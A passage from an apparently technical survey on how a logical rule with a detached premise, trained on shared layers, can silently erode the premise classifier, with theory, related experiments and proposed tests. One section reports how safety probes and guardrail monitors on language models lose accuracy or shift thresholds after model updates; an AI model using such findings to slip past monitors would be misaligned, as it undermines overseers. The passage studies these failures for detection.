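*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-step approximation to choose fine-tuning data that teaches a language model a target task while disturbing its other behaviour as little as possible. It measures this "off-target drift" by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the model's predictions differ before and after training. For a small change to a single sigmoid output, the divergence is ½·a(1 − a)(Δp)². Because this formula squares the change, it gives the same value whether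 the premise falls or rises. The direction matters for a rule, since a fall satisfies the rule vacuously and a rise causes false alarms.

Early in training, Adam behaves much like a simpler method that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derived the one-step formula for this sign method and found that it fine-tuned language models about as well as Adam. Applied to the detached rule with linear shared layers, their formula gives

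Δp(x′) ≈ ε · (u · sign v) · (x′ · sign x),

where sign turns each positive entry into 1 and each negative entry into −1.

The sign method can reverse the direction of the drift. With u = (1, −2) and v = (3, 1), u · v is 1, so plain gradient descent raises the premise. But u · sign v is −1, so the sign method lowers it (for x′ = x, the second bracket is always positive). The coupling is also no longer symmetric, so the effect of "black" on "raven" may differ in size and sign from the effect of "raven" on "black".

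The sign method also removes the factor a c(1 − c). Plain gradient descent makes almost no update for a photograph when the rule hardly applies to it or when the consequent is close to zero, but the sign method still takes a full-sized step. In the case above, with a = 0.67 and c = 0.001, and with a step size of 0.001 for both methods, plain gradient descent lowers the premise's logit by about 0.0000013 and the sign method lowers it by 0.002, about 1,500 times as much. The premise again accounts for 99.5% of the resulting first-order fall in the constraint loss. Adam may therefore turn a negligible drift in the premise into a significant one when the network has learned least about the consequent.

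That comparison assumes that the rule is the only loss. When the same step also includes ordinary labels, the larger of the two gradients sets the sign of each parameter's update. The rule therefore has no effect on a parameter where the label gradient is larger, but it determines the sign where the label gradient is small, as on features that the labels seldom use. Unlike in plain gradient descent, the combined update is not the sum of the rule's contribution and the labels' contribution.

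Malladi and colleagues also note, citing concurrent work, that a fixed kernel can't always describe Adam, for instance late in training with large batches. For single-step estimates, it seems best to use the scale factors of the optimiser being used. *LESS* (2024), another method for choosing fine-tuning data, compared estimates of one example's influence on another under plain gradient descent, the sign method and Adam. The Adam version generally matched or beat the other two for picking training examples.

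### When the two heads are likely to oppose each other

The analysis so far does not determine whether u·v will be negative in a real network, and untrained heads give it no preferred sign. If u and v each have n random, independent entries, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.14 for 50 features and 0.05 for 400. Jacot and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide network with random starting weights, the off-diagonal entries of the tangent kernel vanish and stay at zero throughout training, so a detached premise would not drift. However, this limit describes networks whose tangent features barely change during training. In most useful networks these features do change, and a coupling with a consistent sign is learned during training.

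A plausible hypothesis is that u·v tends to be negative when the two labels exclude each other in the training data, and positive when they occur together. Its support comes from theory and from similar settings.

Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, studied classifiers with one sigmoid output per class, trained on examples that each belong to exactly one of k equally common classes. They proved that at the minimum of the loss, the heads' weight vectors all have the same length and spread out as far as possible from one another. The cosine between any two of them is −1/(k − 1), which is also the correlation between the two classes' labels in such data. This is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for a hundred, so exclusion alone would give only a weak coupling in a classifier with many classes. The proof treats each image's features as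 numbers that training can set freely, so it leaves out the shared layers, whose weights couple the outputs.

Small models built to study how networks store many features in few dimensions show a similar pattern. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that when two features rarely occur together, a model tends to store them in opposing directions. When they often occur together, it tends to store them at right angles, or close together if there is no room for that. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes arrangements in which correlated features reinforce each other. Both papers describe the directions in which a model stores features, and a head's weights need not line up with those directions.

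Real data are more complex than either setting. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*, analysed networks trained on examples that can have several labels at once. They found that the final arrangement of features depends on how common each label is as well as on which labels occur together. Their theory covers a softmax loss, so it does not give a value of u·v for two sigmoid heads, but it is a reason to doubt that label correlation alone determines the angle.

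An experiment by Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, counts against the simple form of the hypothesis. They trained pairs of yes-or-no classifiers on shared convolutional layers, with each classifier detecting one class from the ImageNet photo collection. The cosine between the two loss gradients was higher for similar classes, such as Siberian husky and malamute, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic light and rock python. ImageNet's labels are mutually exclusive in both cases, so visual similarity seems to matter too. The comparison is indirect, because the sign of each loss gradient depends on the sign of the label error. On a photograph of a husky, the two errors have opposite signs, so a positive coupling between the logits produces a negative cosine.

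If the hypothesis is right, the raven rule is more likely to err by applying too often. Most ravens in the data are black, so the two heads should point in similar directions, and raising "black" on one photograph would raise "raven" on others. The opposite error is more likely where the rule contradicts the labels. Suppose each photograph has a single tag, so that some birds are tagged "raven" and others just "bird". The network learns from these labels that a raven is not a bird, and someone adds the rule "if raven, then bird" to correct this. The two heads have learned to oppose each other, so updates that raise "bird" would lower "raven".

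There is also a geometric reason to expect a negative coupling when a rule is badly broken. Split u and v into their parts along the photograph's features h and their parts at right angles to h. Without biases,

u·v = pq/|h|² + (the inner product of the two right-angled parts).

If a photograph breaks the rule and the network is confident in the premise, p is positive. If the network also gives "black" a probability below 0.5, q is negative, so the first term is negative. In the worked example, the first term is all of u·v, which is 2 × (−1)/1 = −2. In a network with hundreds of features, the second term may outweigh the first. If "black" is low only because its head has a strongly negative bias, v·h may be positive, in which case the argument fails.

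For a given network, measuring the drift is safer than guessing the angle. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) updated the shared layers with one task's gradient, kept a second task's head fixed, and compared that task's loss before and after. To measure premise drift this way, one would take a trial step with the detached constraint loss, compare the premise's logits on a fixed set of photographs before and after the step, and then restore the old weights. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) also includes the updates to the heads in the comparison, which is closer to real training but mixes the rule's effect with that of the labels.

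The coupling is also a sum over layers, so one can see which shared layers contribute most. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval*, made this layer-by-layer comparison for two losses that train the same text encoder in an image search system. They counted as conflict only the gradient disagreement beyond what two batches of the same loss produce. This conflict peaked in the encoder's middle and deep layers.

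## What happens to the premise over many updates

Training repeats the step thousands of times, so small changes in the premise can add up. In the worked example, the premise's coupling with the consequent was −2 and the consequent's coupling with itself was 3. If both stay constant, the premise's logit falls by two thirds of a unit for every unit that the consequent's logit rises, whatever the learning rate. The table shows how the values for the same photograph change as the rule raises "black".

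| Black | Raven, couplings constant | Truth value of the rule | Truth value if "raven" had stayed at 0.88 | Raven, couplings recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.604 | 0.560 | 0.79 |
| 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.822 | 0.763 | 0.71 |
| 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.940 | 0.895 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.61 |

By the time the consequent's logit has risen from −1 to 2, the premise has fallen from 0.88 to 0.50. The rule's truth value is then 0.94. It would have been 0.895 if the premise had stayed at 0.88, so the drift makes the rule look better satisfied than the change in "black" alone would.

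The premise can drift even further with a detach than without one. In the example from van Krieken and colleagues, "raven" started at 0.6 and "black" at 0.5. Without a detach, "raven" ended at about 0.3. With the premise detached and the same −2/3 ratio between the logits, "raven" would fall to 0.26 by the time "black" reached 0.9.

### When the couplings change

The last column of the table shows the result of updating the example's actual weights in very small steps, without assuming that the couplings stay constant. Here the premise falls only to 0.66 by the time "black" reaches 0.88.

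The difference comes from the consequent head. Each step adds a small multiple of the photograph's features h to that head's weights v, so the product u·v gains a multiple of u·h, which is the premise's logit. While the network still classifies the photograph as a raven, this logit is positive and the negative coupling weakens. Once the logit falls below zero, the coupling becomes more negative. In the example, the premise approaches 0.5 and never crosses it, but a small change to the premise head's weights changes this outcome. With weights (2, −0.5) instead of (2, 0), the premise also starts at 0.88, but it crosses 0.5 when "black" reaches 0.89 and keeps falling.

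Deeper networks have no such formula, but researchers have measured how fast their couplings change. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the data, then kept changing at a steady rate. A coupling measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the drift of a network trained from scratch.

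Hard targets are another source of change. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) explain that no finite logit fits a hard label perfectly, so the logits keep growing and even a very wide network leaves the regime of constant couplings. They prove that wide networks stay in this regime if training penalizes moving away from the starting weights or uses soft targets that give every class some probability. The detached rule resembles a hard label in this respect, because for a fixed premise, a(1 − c) reaches zero only at an infinite logit.

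Treating the couplings as constant is most reasonable for short fine-tuning runs that stay near the pretrained weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, with penalties of different strengths for moving away from those weights. They compared its outputs with those of a linearised copy, whose couplings are constant by construction. On a sentiment task, the distance between the two sets of outputs rose from 1.7 under the strongest penalty to 3.4 under the weakest, although it was 2.8 with no penalty.

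### Is the drift aimed at the premise?

Detaching removes the only part of the gradient that is certain to lower the premise on the training photograph. In the remaining part, −a∇c, the premise's value a only scales the step, and this part does not depend on whether the step will raise or lower the premise.

If the premise head is u = (2, 4) instead of u = (2, 0), the logit on the worked photograph is still 2 and the premise is still 0.88, so the detached rule makes exactly the same change to the shared layers and the consequent head. But the coupling is now +2, and the step raises the premise to 0.91, whereas with the original head it lowered the premise to 0.84. Because the update is the same in both cases, it cannot be aimed at either raising or lowering the premise.

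This doesn't make the drift harmless. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a behaviour may still occur incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the example of a simulated agent whose short route is blocked by a person. The modified objective gives the agent no reason to push the person into the river, so it takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short one. Similarly, a detached rule has no term that rewards a false premise, but a false premise still reduces what the rule requires.

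### How false premises accumulate

The push on the consequent's logit has strength a c(1 − c), so it weakens as the premise's value a falls. Suppose "raven" starts at 0.88 and "black" at 0.05, and the premise's logit falls three units for every unit the consequent's rises. This ratio requires the premise head to have much larger weights than the consequent head, which is plausible if only the premise has been trained on labels. By the time "black" reaches 0.27, "raven" has fallen to 0.018 and the rule's truth value is 0.987.

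Under plain gradient descent, raising "black" from 0.27 to 0.50 takes about ten times as many steps as raising it from 0.05 to 0.27. If the premise had stayed at 0.88, it would take only a fifth as many. Training has in effect stalled with the premise false and the consequent unlearned, and the rule has no term that would raise the premise again. Adam would partly offset the slowdown by enlarging small gradients, but the larger steps would also keep lowering the premise.

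Model selection can favour false premises even when the training steps do not. Engineers usually save several checkpoints, or train with several settings, and keep the one with the best score. If the score is the constraint loss, they will keep a run that outputs 0.50 for raven and 0.80 for black (loss 0.100) over one that outputs 0.88 for both (loss 0.105), even though the first run is worse at both outputs.

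Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of selection in a small prediction task. The network had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, which lowered future losses but not the current one. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many networks in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the networks often learned to guess above 0.5.

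Only the method of choosing between networks had changed, while the loss stayed the same. Picking checkpoints by constraint loss is a weaker form of the same selection. Scoring every checkpoint with the premise values recorded before constraint training removes the advantage a checkpoint gets from lower premise values.

### An update that follows no loss

The detached update is not the gradient of the constraint loss, so it can raise that loss. In general, it is not the gradient of any loss.

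To see why, suppose one parameter sets "raven" and another sets "black", and move them around a closed path:

1. With "raven" at 0.9, raise "black" from 0.2 to 0.9. The detached gradient counts this as a fall in loss of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
2. Lower "raven" to 0.1. The detached gradient counts this as no change.
3. Lower "black" back to 0.2. This counts as a rise of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.
4. Raise "raven" back to 0.9, again with no change.

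The network is back where it started, but the changes add up to a fall of 0.56. For a true loss they would add up to zero.

The general test compares second derivatives. If −a∇c is the gradient of some loss, then every pair of parameters wᵢ and wⱼ must satisfy

(∂a/∂wᵢ)(∂c/∂wⱼ) = (∂a/∂wⱼ)(∂c/∂wᵢ).

Two separate heads violate this. If wᵢ is in the premise head and wⱼ in the consequent head, the left side is generally nonzero and the right side is zero.

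An exception occurs when the reverse rule, "if black, then raven", is added and its premise is detached too. The two updates then sum to −a∇c − c∇a, which is the exact gradient of −ac. The pair therefore has a proper loss, but a network minimizes it by classifying every photograph as a black raven.

Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, give a general definition of such updates. They write the loss as a function of two copies of the parameters, one inside the stop-gradient and one outside, and differentiate only with respect to the outside copy. The result is a semi-gradient, and following it can make the parameters cycle. The detached rule can't cause cycling on a single photograph, because each small step raises the consequent's logit, but that argument fails once label losses are added.

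Shen and colleagues also proved that some stop-gradient losses have the correct solution as their only resting point, and that for one image-generation method this is true only with the stop-gradient. Their general result covers squared errors between a prediction and a detached target. It does not cover the detached rule, which is a product of two outputs.

The constraint loss can rise for many steps under a positive coupling. Suppose the classifiers give a photograph 0.50 for "raven" and 0.05 for "black", with a constant coupling half as large as the consequent's coupling with itself. The constraint loss climbs from 0.475 to 0.55 and returns to its starting value only when "black" has reached 0.39 and "raven" 0.78. Someone watching only the loss might stop this run as a failure, even though "black" is rising, and would miss the rise in "raven".

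### The comparison with temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a network to estimate the value V(s) of a situation s, which is the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each move to a new situation s′ with reward r, it adjusts V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), where the discount γ is below 1. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) notes that treating the target as a constant is standard practice. But the same network computes V(s) and V(s′), so the update also changes the target.

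*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the effect of differentiating the target from the effect of sharing parameters. The stop-gradient removes only the first. Situations still share parameters in a network, so an update for one situation also changes the network's outputs for others, which doesn't happen in a table with a separate entry for each situation.

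TD learning also has no loss whose gradient gives its updates. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) credits the proof to a 2011 thesis by Hamid Maei, and *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) sketches it for linear estimates. For a single move from s to s′, the test on second derivatives requires the features of s and s′ to be proportional, which is the same kind of condition as for the rule. The average over many moves can pass the test even when the single moves fail it. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) reports that the average update is an exact gradient when the process is reversible, meaning that moves from s to s′ are as frequent as moves back. The pair of opposite rules works for a similar reason, because each supplies the term that the other lacks.

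A classic example shows that the moving target can make estimates diverge. Two situations share one parameter θ, with estimated values θ and 2θ, and no reward ever arrives, so both true values are 0. If training updates only the first situation, its target is 2γθ, where γ is the discount factor. Raising the estimate by 1 raises the target by 2γ, so the target rises faster than the estimate when γ is above ½. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, θ grows by 8% per step, and an estimate that starts at 1 passes 2,000 within a hundred steps.

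The outcome here also depends on the couplings. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used the tangent kernel to describe how an update for one situation and action changes the estimates for others. If the network generalises too strongly, a small overestimate also raises the targets, and training on those targets makes the overestimate larger. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) derives a test for divergence from a matrix equal to γ times the couplings between targets and predictions, minus the couplings among the predictions. Once the kernel has settled, the error diverges if any eigenvalue of this matrix has a positive real part. In the example with two situations, the matrix is the single number 2γ − 1, which is positive when γ is above the same threshold of ½.

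The comparison with TD learning is limited, because there the detached quantity is the value that the prediction moves towards, whereas in the rule it is the weight on a push. The premise also can't diverge, since it stays between 0 and 1. A positive coupling can still reinforce itself, because raising "black" raises "raven", which strengthens the push on "black", but the push fades as "black" approaches 1. The likely damage is a wrong classification, which is easier to miss than diverging values.

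Couplings may also depend on the type of training. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) found that TD learning tends to produce networks whose gradients for different inputs have small inner products, while supervised learning seems to do the opposite. It is an open question whether a detached rule, which is usually trained alongside ordinary labels, would shrink its own couplings.

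The condition for stability carries over best. Asadi and colleagues proved that TD learning converges if the update depends more strongly on the parameters being trained than on those that produce the target, under assumptions that exclude most deep networks. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) extended this to very wide two-layer networks that learn their own features. There, added noise and a penalty on large weights provide a steadying pull, and training converges when this pull outweighs the effect of the moving target. The pull also biases the learned values. For a detached rule, the premise's own labels are the obvious source of such a pull.

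### The pull of the premise's own labels

On a photograph labelled "raven", the standard label loss (cross-entropy) raises the premise's logit with strength (1 − a) times the premise's coupling with itself, which is 5 in the worked example. The rule lowers the logit with strength 2a c(1 − c), which is at most a/2. With constant couplings and equal weights on the two losses, the label's effect is guaranteed to be stronger whenever the premise is below 0.91. If the rule has ten times the weight of the labels, this is guaranteed only below 0.50. The drift is also temporary, because the rule's effect disappears as "black" approaches 1, while the label continues to raise the logit.

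An unlabelled photograph has no label to correct its drift. Labels on other photographs help only if the drift also appears on a labelled photograph and the correction there carries back. In the linear example, both effects are proportional to the overlap x·x′. For photographs of unit length, an overlap of 0.6 therefore gives about 36% of the correction that the photograph's own label would give, and an overlap of 0.1 gives about 1%.

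The drift can also be hard to see on labelled photographs. Suppose an update lowers every raven's logit by 1. The premise for a well-fitted labelled raven falls from 0.99 to 0.97, which barely changes its label loss, while the premise for an unlabelled raven falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Labels for other birds also lower the premise on photographs that resemble those birds, and some of those photographs may show ravens.

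Rules matter most on these unlabelled inputs. In the missing-sixes task of Li and colleagues, the premise is that a turned six reads as a 9, but the labelled nines are all upright nines and no turned six has a label. In Takemura and Inoue's runs with Semantic Loss, the premise ended up false on every turned six despite those labels. That loss lowered the premise's probability directly, whereas a detached rule affects the premise only indirectly, so the result overstates the danger for a detached rule. It does show that even many labels for a class can fail to protect the premise on the inputs where the rule applies. Labelling a few turned sixes as "reads as a 9" would train the classifier to keep the premise true on those inputs.

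## Evidence that training some outputs degrades another, and tests for it

No published experiment seems to have trained a rule with a detached premise on shared layers and measured how the premise changed. Premise drift in that setting is inferred, and the measurements all come from related settings.

### How close the existing experiments come

In the closest match in form, *Zero-shot Multi-Domain Dialog State Tracking Using Descriptive Rules*, Altszyler, Brusco and colleagues (2020) trained a network to track what a user wants during a conversation with a booking assistant. They replaced all the price-range labels with twelve rules, using the loss a(1 − c). Half of the rules carry a price forward. If the network last predicted "expensive hotel" and the user has not mentioned a cheap or moderate price, the next prediction should also be "expensive hotel". The same network produces both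 the premise and the consequent of these rules, and the researchers recommend blocking the gradient through the premise in such cases.

They measured the outputs that no rule mentions, such as the hotel's area, but not the premise. At the highest rule weight, the F1 score for these outputs was 0.581, compared with 0.817 for a network without rules. So heavily weighted rules can damage other outputs that share the same layers. The evidence at moderate weights is unclear because each weight had only three runs, the scores without rules had a spread of about 0.085, and the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about which of the two middle weights did harm.

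Andreoni and colleagues detached the premises in a network where one encoder outputs every concept, and the concepts ended up correct. This is evidence that a detached premise can stay correct on shared layers. But three other losses also trained the encoder. One used labels for whole games, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and another required the next state to be predictable from the current one. The encoder also started from scratch, so there was no earlier premise to compare with.

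None of the other experiments uses a logical rule. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) best isolates the route through the shared layers, using a very small network. Studies of language models test what happens to a classifier with fixed weights when the layers below it change, but they train the whole language model on text.

| Experiment | What changes the shared layers | Head of the output in question | Comparison before and after |
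|---|---|---|---|
| Altszyler and colleagues | Rules and labels | Trained | None for the premise |
| Andreoni and colleagues | Rules and three other losses | Trained | None |
| Samanta and colleagues | Losses on 15 other outputs | Fixed | Features only |
| Language-model classifiers | Further training of the model | Fixed | Yes |

### Fifteen outputs that weaken a sixteenth

Samanta and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. The input has 16 numbers, each of which is zero 90% of the time. The encoder, which represents the shared layers, compresses them into four hidden values. Each input number has a vector in this four-dimensional space, with its own direction and a length that measures how strongly the number affects the hidden values. Sixteen heads each use the four hidden values to estimate one input number.

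They represented two inputs, A and B, as vectors of length 0.2 pointing in exactly opposite directions. With the encoder fixed, they trained 30 such models to reconstruct their inputs and then trained each one to stop reporting B. Afterwards, output B was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.504. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random input containing B above a random input without B, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A linear probe, which is a new linear classifier trained here to detect B from the hidden values, had an AUROC of 0.867, so those values still contained information about B.

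Then they let the encoder change and trained copies of each model for 5,000 steps in three ways. They also tested a more flexible probe built from decision trees.

| Training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Error on the other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.0228 |
| The 15 other outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.0152 |
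| The 15 other outputs, with input B set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.0162 |
| Output B only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.0270 |

When only the other outputs trained, no gradient passed through output B and its head's weights did not change. This separation is stricter than detaching a premise. B's direction still shrank to about an eightieth of its length, and the linear probe did little better than guessing.

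The run with input B set to zero used the same losses and batches, but B never disturbed the other outputs, so training did not change B's direction. The shrinkage therefore came from B's presence in the inputs that the other heads had to reconstruct.

Even in this control, the linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.702. B's own direction had not moved, so the other features had probably moved and now overlapped with B in a way that a linear classifier could not separate. The tree probe's score barely changed, at 0.927. A premise head could likewise fail because its own feature fades or because other features come to overlap with it.

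The loss of B reduced the other outputs' error by only 0.0076 in the main run and 0.0066 in the control, so a small benefit was enough to remove almost all of B when nothing counteracted it.

### Why independent features fade

Samanta and colleagues support the result with a theorem. For linear heads it takes a simple form. Let e be B's direction, uᵢ the weights of another head, σ² the variance of input B and n the number of outputs. If B is independent of the other inputs, the error on the other outputs is

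L(e) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · Σᵢ (uᵢ·e)².

The proof expands the squared error. B's deviation from its average carries no information about the other heads' targets, so the terms that multiply it by the existing errors average to zero. This leaves the square of the disturbance from B, which can only add to the error. Gradient descent on e then shrinks every part of B's direction that affects the other heads. If the heads stay fixed, these parts decay exponentially, and any part perpendicular to every uᵢ does not change.

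In the autoencoder, 15 heads read only four hidden values, so their weights almost certainly cover all four dimensions and leave no direction for B that the heads don't read. The raven network has 50 features and a single linear "black" head, so the sum has one term, and training "black" penalizes the raven's direction along only one of the 50 dimensions. Severe fading therefore seems more likely when many outputs share few features than when one rule acts on a wide layer.

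The theorem also fits training on the labels for "black" better than it fits the rule. It assumes that outputs are trained towards targets unrelated to B, whereas the rule pushes "black" up exactly when the network detects a raven. Even the labels don't fully meet this assumption, because being a raven and being black are not independent. If two features occur together, one can help to predict the other, so training may keep or even strengthen it. Still, the theorem suggests another possible source of drift, since ordinary training on the consequent's labels could degrade the premise's features even with the rule switched off.

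A loss on output B partly protects it. When Samanta and colleagues trained all 16 outputs to reconstruct their inputs, with no penalty on B, the length of B's direction averaged 0.34. But the models varied widely, and the linear probe averaged 0.784, below its starting point. A very low learning rate for the encoder also helped. In runs that included the penalty on B, the direction kept about 81% of its length when the encoder learned at a hundredth of the heads' rate, but only 6% at a tenth.

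Some information about B remained, since the tree probe still scored 0.718, but it was fragile. Adding noise of 10% of the original size of the hidden values lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506, compared with 0.915 before the training.

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that training on unrelated outputs always deletes a feature, and they leave real models and related features as open questions. Their model is tiny, the target is a known input number, and the theorem does not cover training in which Adam updates everything at once. With ReLU heads, the theorem holds only as long as B does not affect which outputs are clipped to zero. The experiment is also limited as evidence about a detached premise, because output B was already silent when the 5,000 steps began. It shows the features under an output fading, not a working classifier starting to fail.

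### Classifiers on language models that keep training

The before-and-after comparison missing for the autoencoder is available for language models. Safety researchers often train a linear probe on a model's internal features to detect, say, harmful requests. If the model is then trained further while the probe stays the same, the probe is like a premise head with fixed weights.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four such probes on two models. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 14% it ended below 0.70. Rounding the weights to save memory, with no training on new data, caused a fall of that size in only about 2% of cases. Across all updates, large falls were most common for a probe that detects personal information (57%) and least common for one that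 separates requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes (8%).

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. He trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. One reason is that a linear classifier's score changes only when features move along its weight vector, so even large movements at right angles to that vector don't affect the score.

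Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of layer. Duan tested six fixed layers, regardless of how well they separated the classes, while Tsatsos picked the layers where the classes were easiest to separate before the update.

AUROC can also stay nearly the same while a fixed threshold produces more errors. If every score falls by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but fewer inputs clear the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold so that each probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed while the model changed. In 18 comparisons, no AUROC moved by more than 0.0058. But the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of them, and in the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%. In one comparison the scores fell instead, and the share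 of harmful prompts detected dropped from 74% to 37% while the AUROC slipped from 0.978 to 0.973.

Tsatsos's own probes show the same pattern. With the threshold unchanged, they flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

This is the most useful lesson from these studies for premise drift, because one training step can move the value of "raven" in the same direction on many photographs, as in the linear example. Such a shift would change AUROC little, but it would affect the rule, which uses the premise's value as a weight.

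Shire and Kim also have some evidence on the coupling. They fine-tuned one model on general instructions and on data about safe and unsafe answers, and measured how the average features of harmless prompts moved. With the general data, the cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was at most 0.003 in absolute value. With one of the safety collections it was between 0.035 and 0.046, while a random direction would give about 0.012. These cosines are small, but the features moved so far that detection rose by 10 to 27 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for the general data. Training on the related task thus changed the classifier's output more. Duan's results fit this pattern less well, since fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probe fairly stable.

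The shift in detection was larger after 25 steps of fine-tuning than after 100 or 400, so a check only at the end of a run could miss the largest shift.

Late stages of training often cause little change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of the OLMo models. Three successive stages after the base model had almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.998. The base model's direction differed more from theirs, with cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 for the two model sizes. Shire and Kim also found little change across similar late stages, with the share of harmless prompts flagged changing by less than a quarter in all four comparisons.

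None of these studies trains a consequent head, and in most of them the updates change far more than training on one rule would. The studies make drift in a fixed head's outputs plausible, but they do not measure how large it would be for a detached premise.

### Tests for a real run

The size and even the direction of the drift depend on the network, so anyone who uses a detached premise on shared layers should measure the drift. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong.

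The simplest test is premise recall, which measures how often the classifier still gives the premise more than 0.5 on labelled inputs where it is true. The inputs should resemble those on which the rule acts, such as turned sixes in the missing-sixes task. Recording the average logit also helps, because it can fall before any classification changes.

Recall should be reported with a matching count of false alarms on inputs where the premise is false. For example, in one attempt to revive output B, Samanta and colleagues replaced its score with the absolute value. This made the output larger, but it responded more strongly to inputs without B than to inputs with it, and the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

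Comparing the premise classifier with a saved copy is a more sensitive test, and it needs no labels to detect a change. The test saves the classifier and its layers before constraint training starts, then later runs both versions on the same inputs with random elements such as dropout switched off. For example, recall on ravens might fall from 90% to 87%. If the two figures come from separate sets of 200 photographs, the 3-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If they come from the same 200 photographs, and the scores of six ravens fell below 0.5 while none rose above it, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is about 1 in 32. Labels are still needed to tell whether the classifier got worse, because the saved copy may have been wrong.

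A test should split the rule's score into separate rates for the premise and the consequent, as Takemura and Inoue did for the sixes. Over all inputs where the saved copy's premise was true, these rates measure how often the premise is now false and how often the consequent is true.

Over a long run, the premise's share of the fall in the constraint loss depends on the order in which the changes in the outputs are counted, a problem the two rates avoid. For the photograph whose "raven" went from 0.88 to 0.50 while "black" went from 0.27 to 0.88, the loss fell from 0.642 to 0.060. The premise accounts for 8% of that fall if the change in "black" is counted first, and 48% if the change in "raven" is counted first.

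Because labels, weight decay and ordinary training also change the premise classifier, a paired run without the constraint shows whether the rule caused any of the change. The second run should start from the same weights and optimiser state and use the same batches. Several pairs with different random seeds are better than one, since the large spread between Altszyler and colleagues' runs without rules suggests that a single pair could easily mislead.

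The last test is to train a new premise head on labelled inputs, with the shared layers frozen as they are after training, and then evaluate it on other labelled inputs. If the new head classifies those accurately, the information is still in the features and the old head no longer matches them. If it doesn't, the features have deteriorated.

| Old head | New linear head | More flexible classifier | Likely explanation |
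|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | As good as before | Not needed | The head no longer matches the features |
| Worse | Worse | As good as before | The information is there, but a linear head can't read it |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The features have become weaker or have been lost |

Both outcomes occur in practice. In Duan's experiments, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the damage was a mismatch. In the autoencoder, the linear probe was also refitted, but it still fell to 0.508. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a language model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but refitted probes showed no trend, which suggests the model still encoded the information but used it less well.

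The right baseline for a refitted head is a head refitted on the old features, not the original head. Tsatsos found that probes trained on the newer models beat the original probes on the base models in all eight cases, so a new head can appear to restore full performance even when the features have lost some information.

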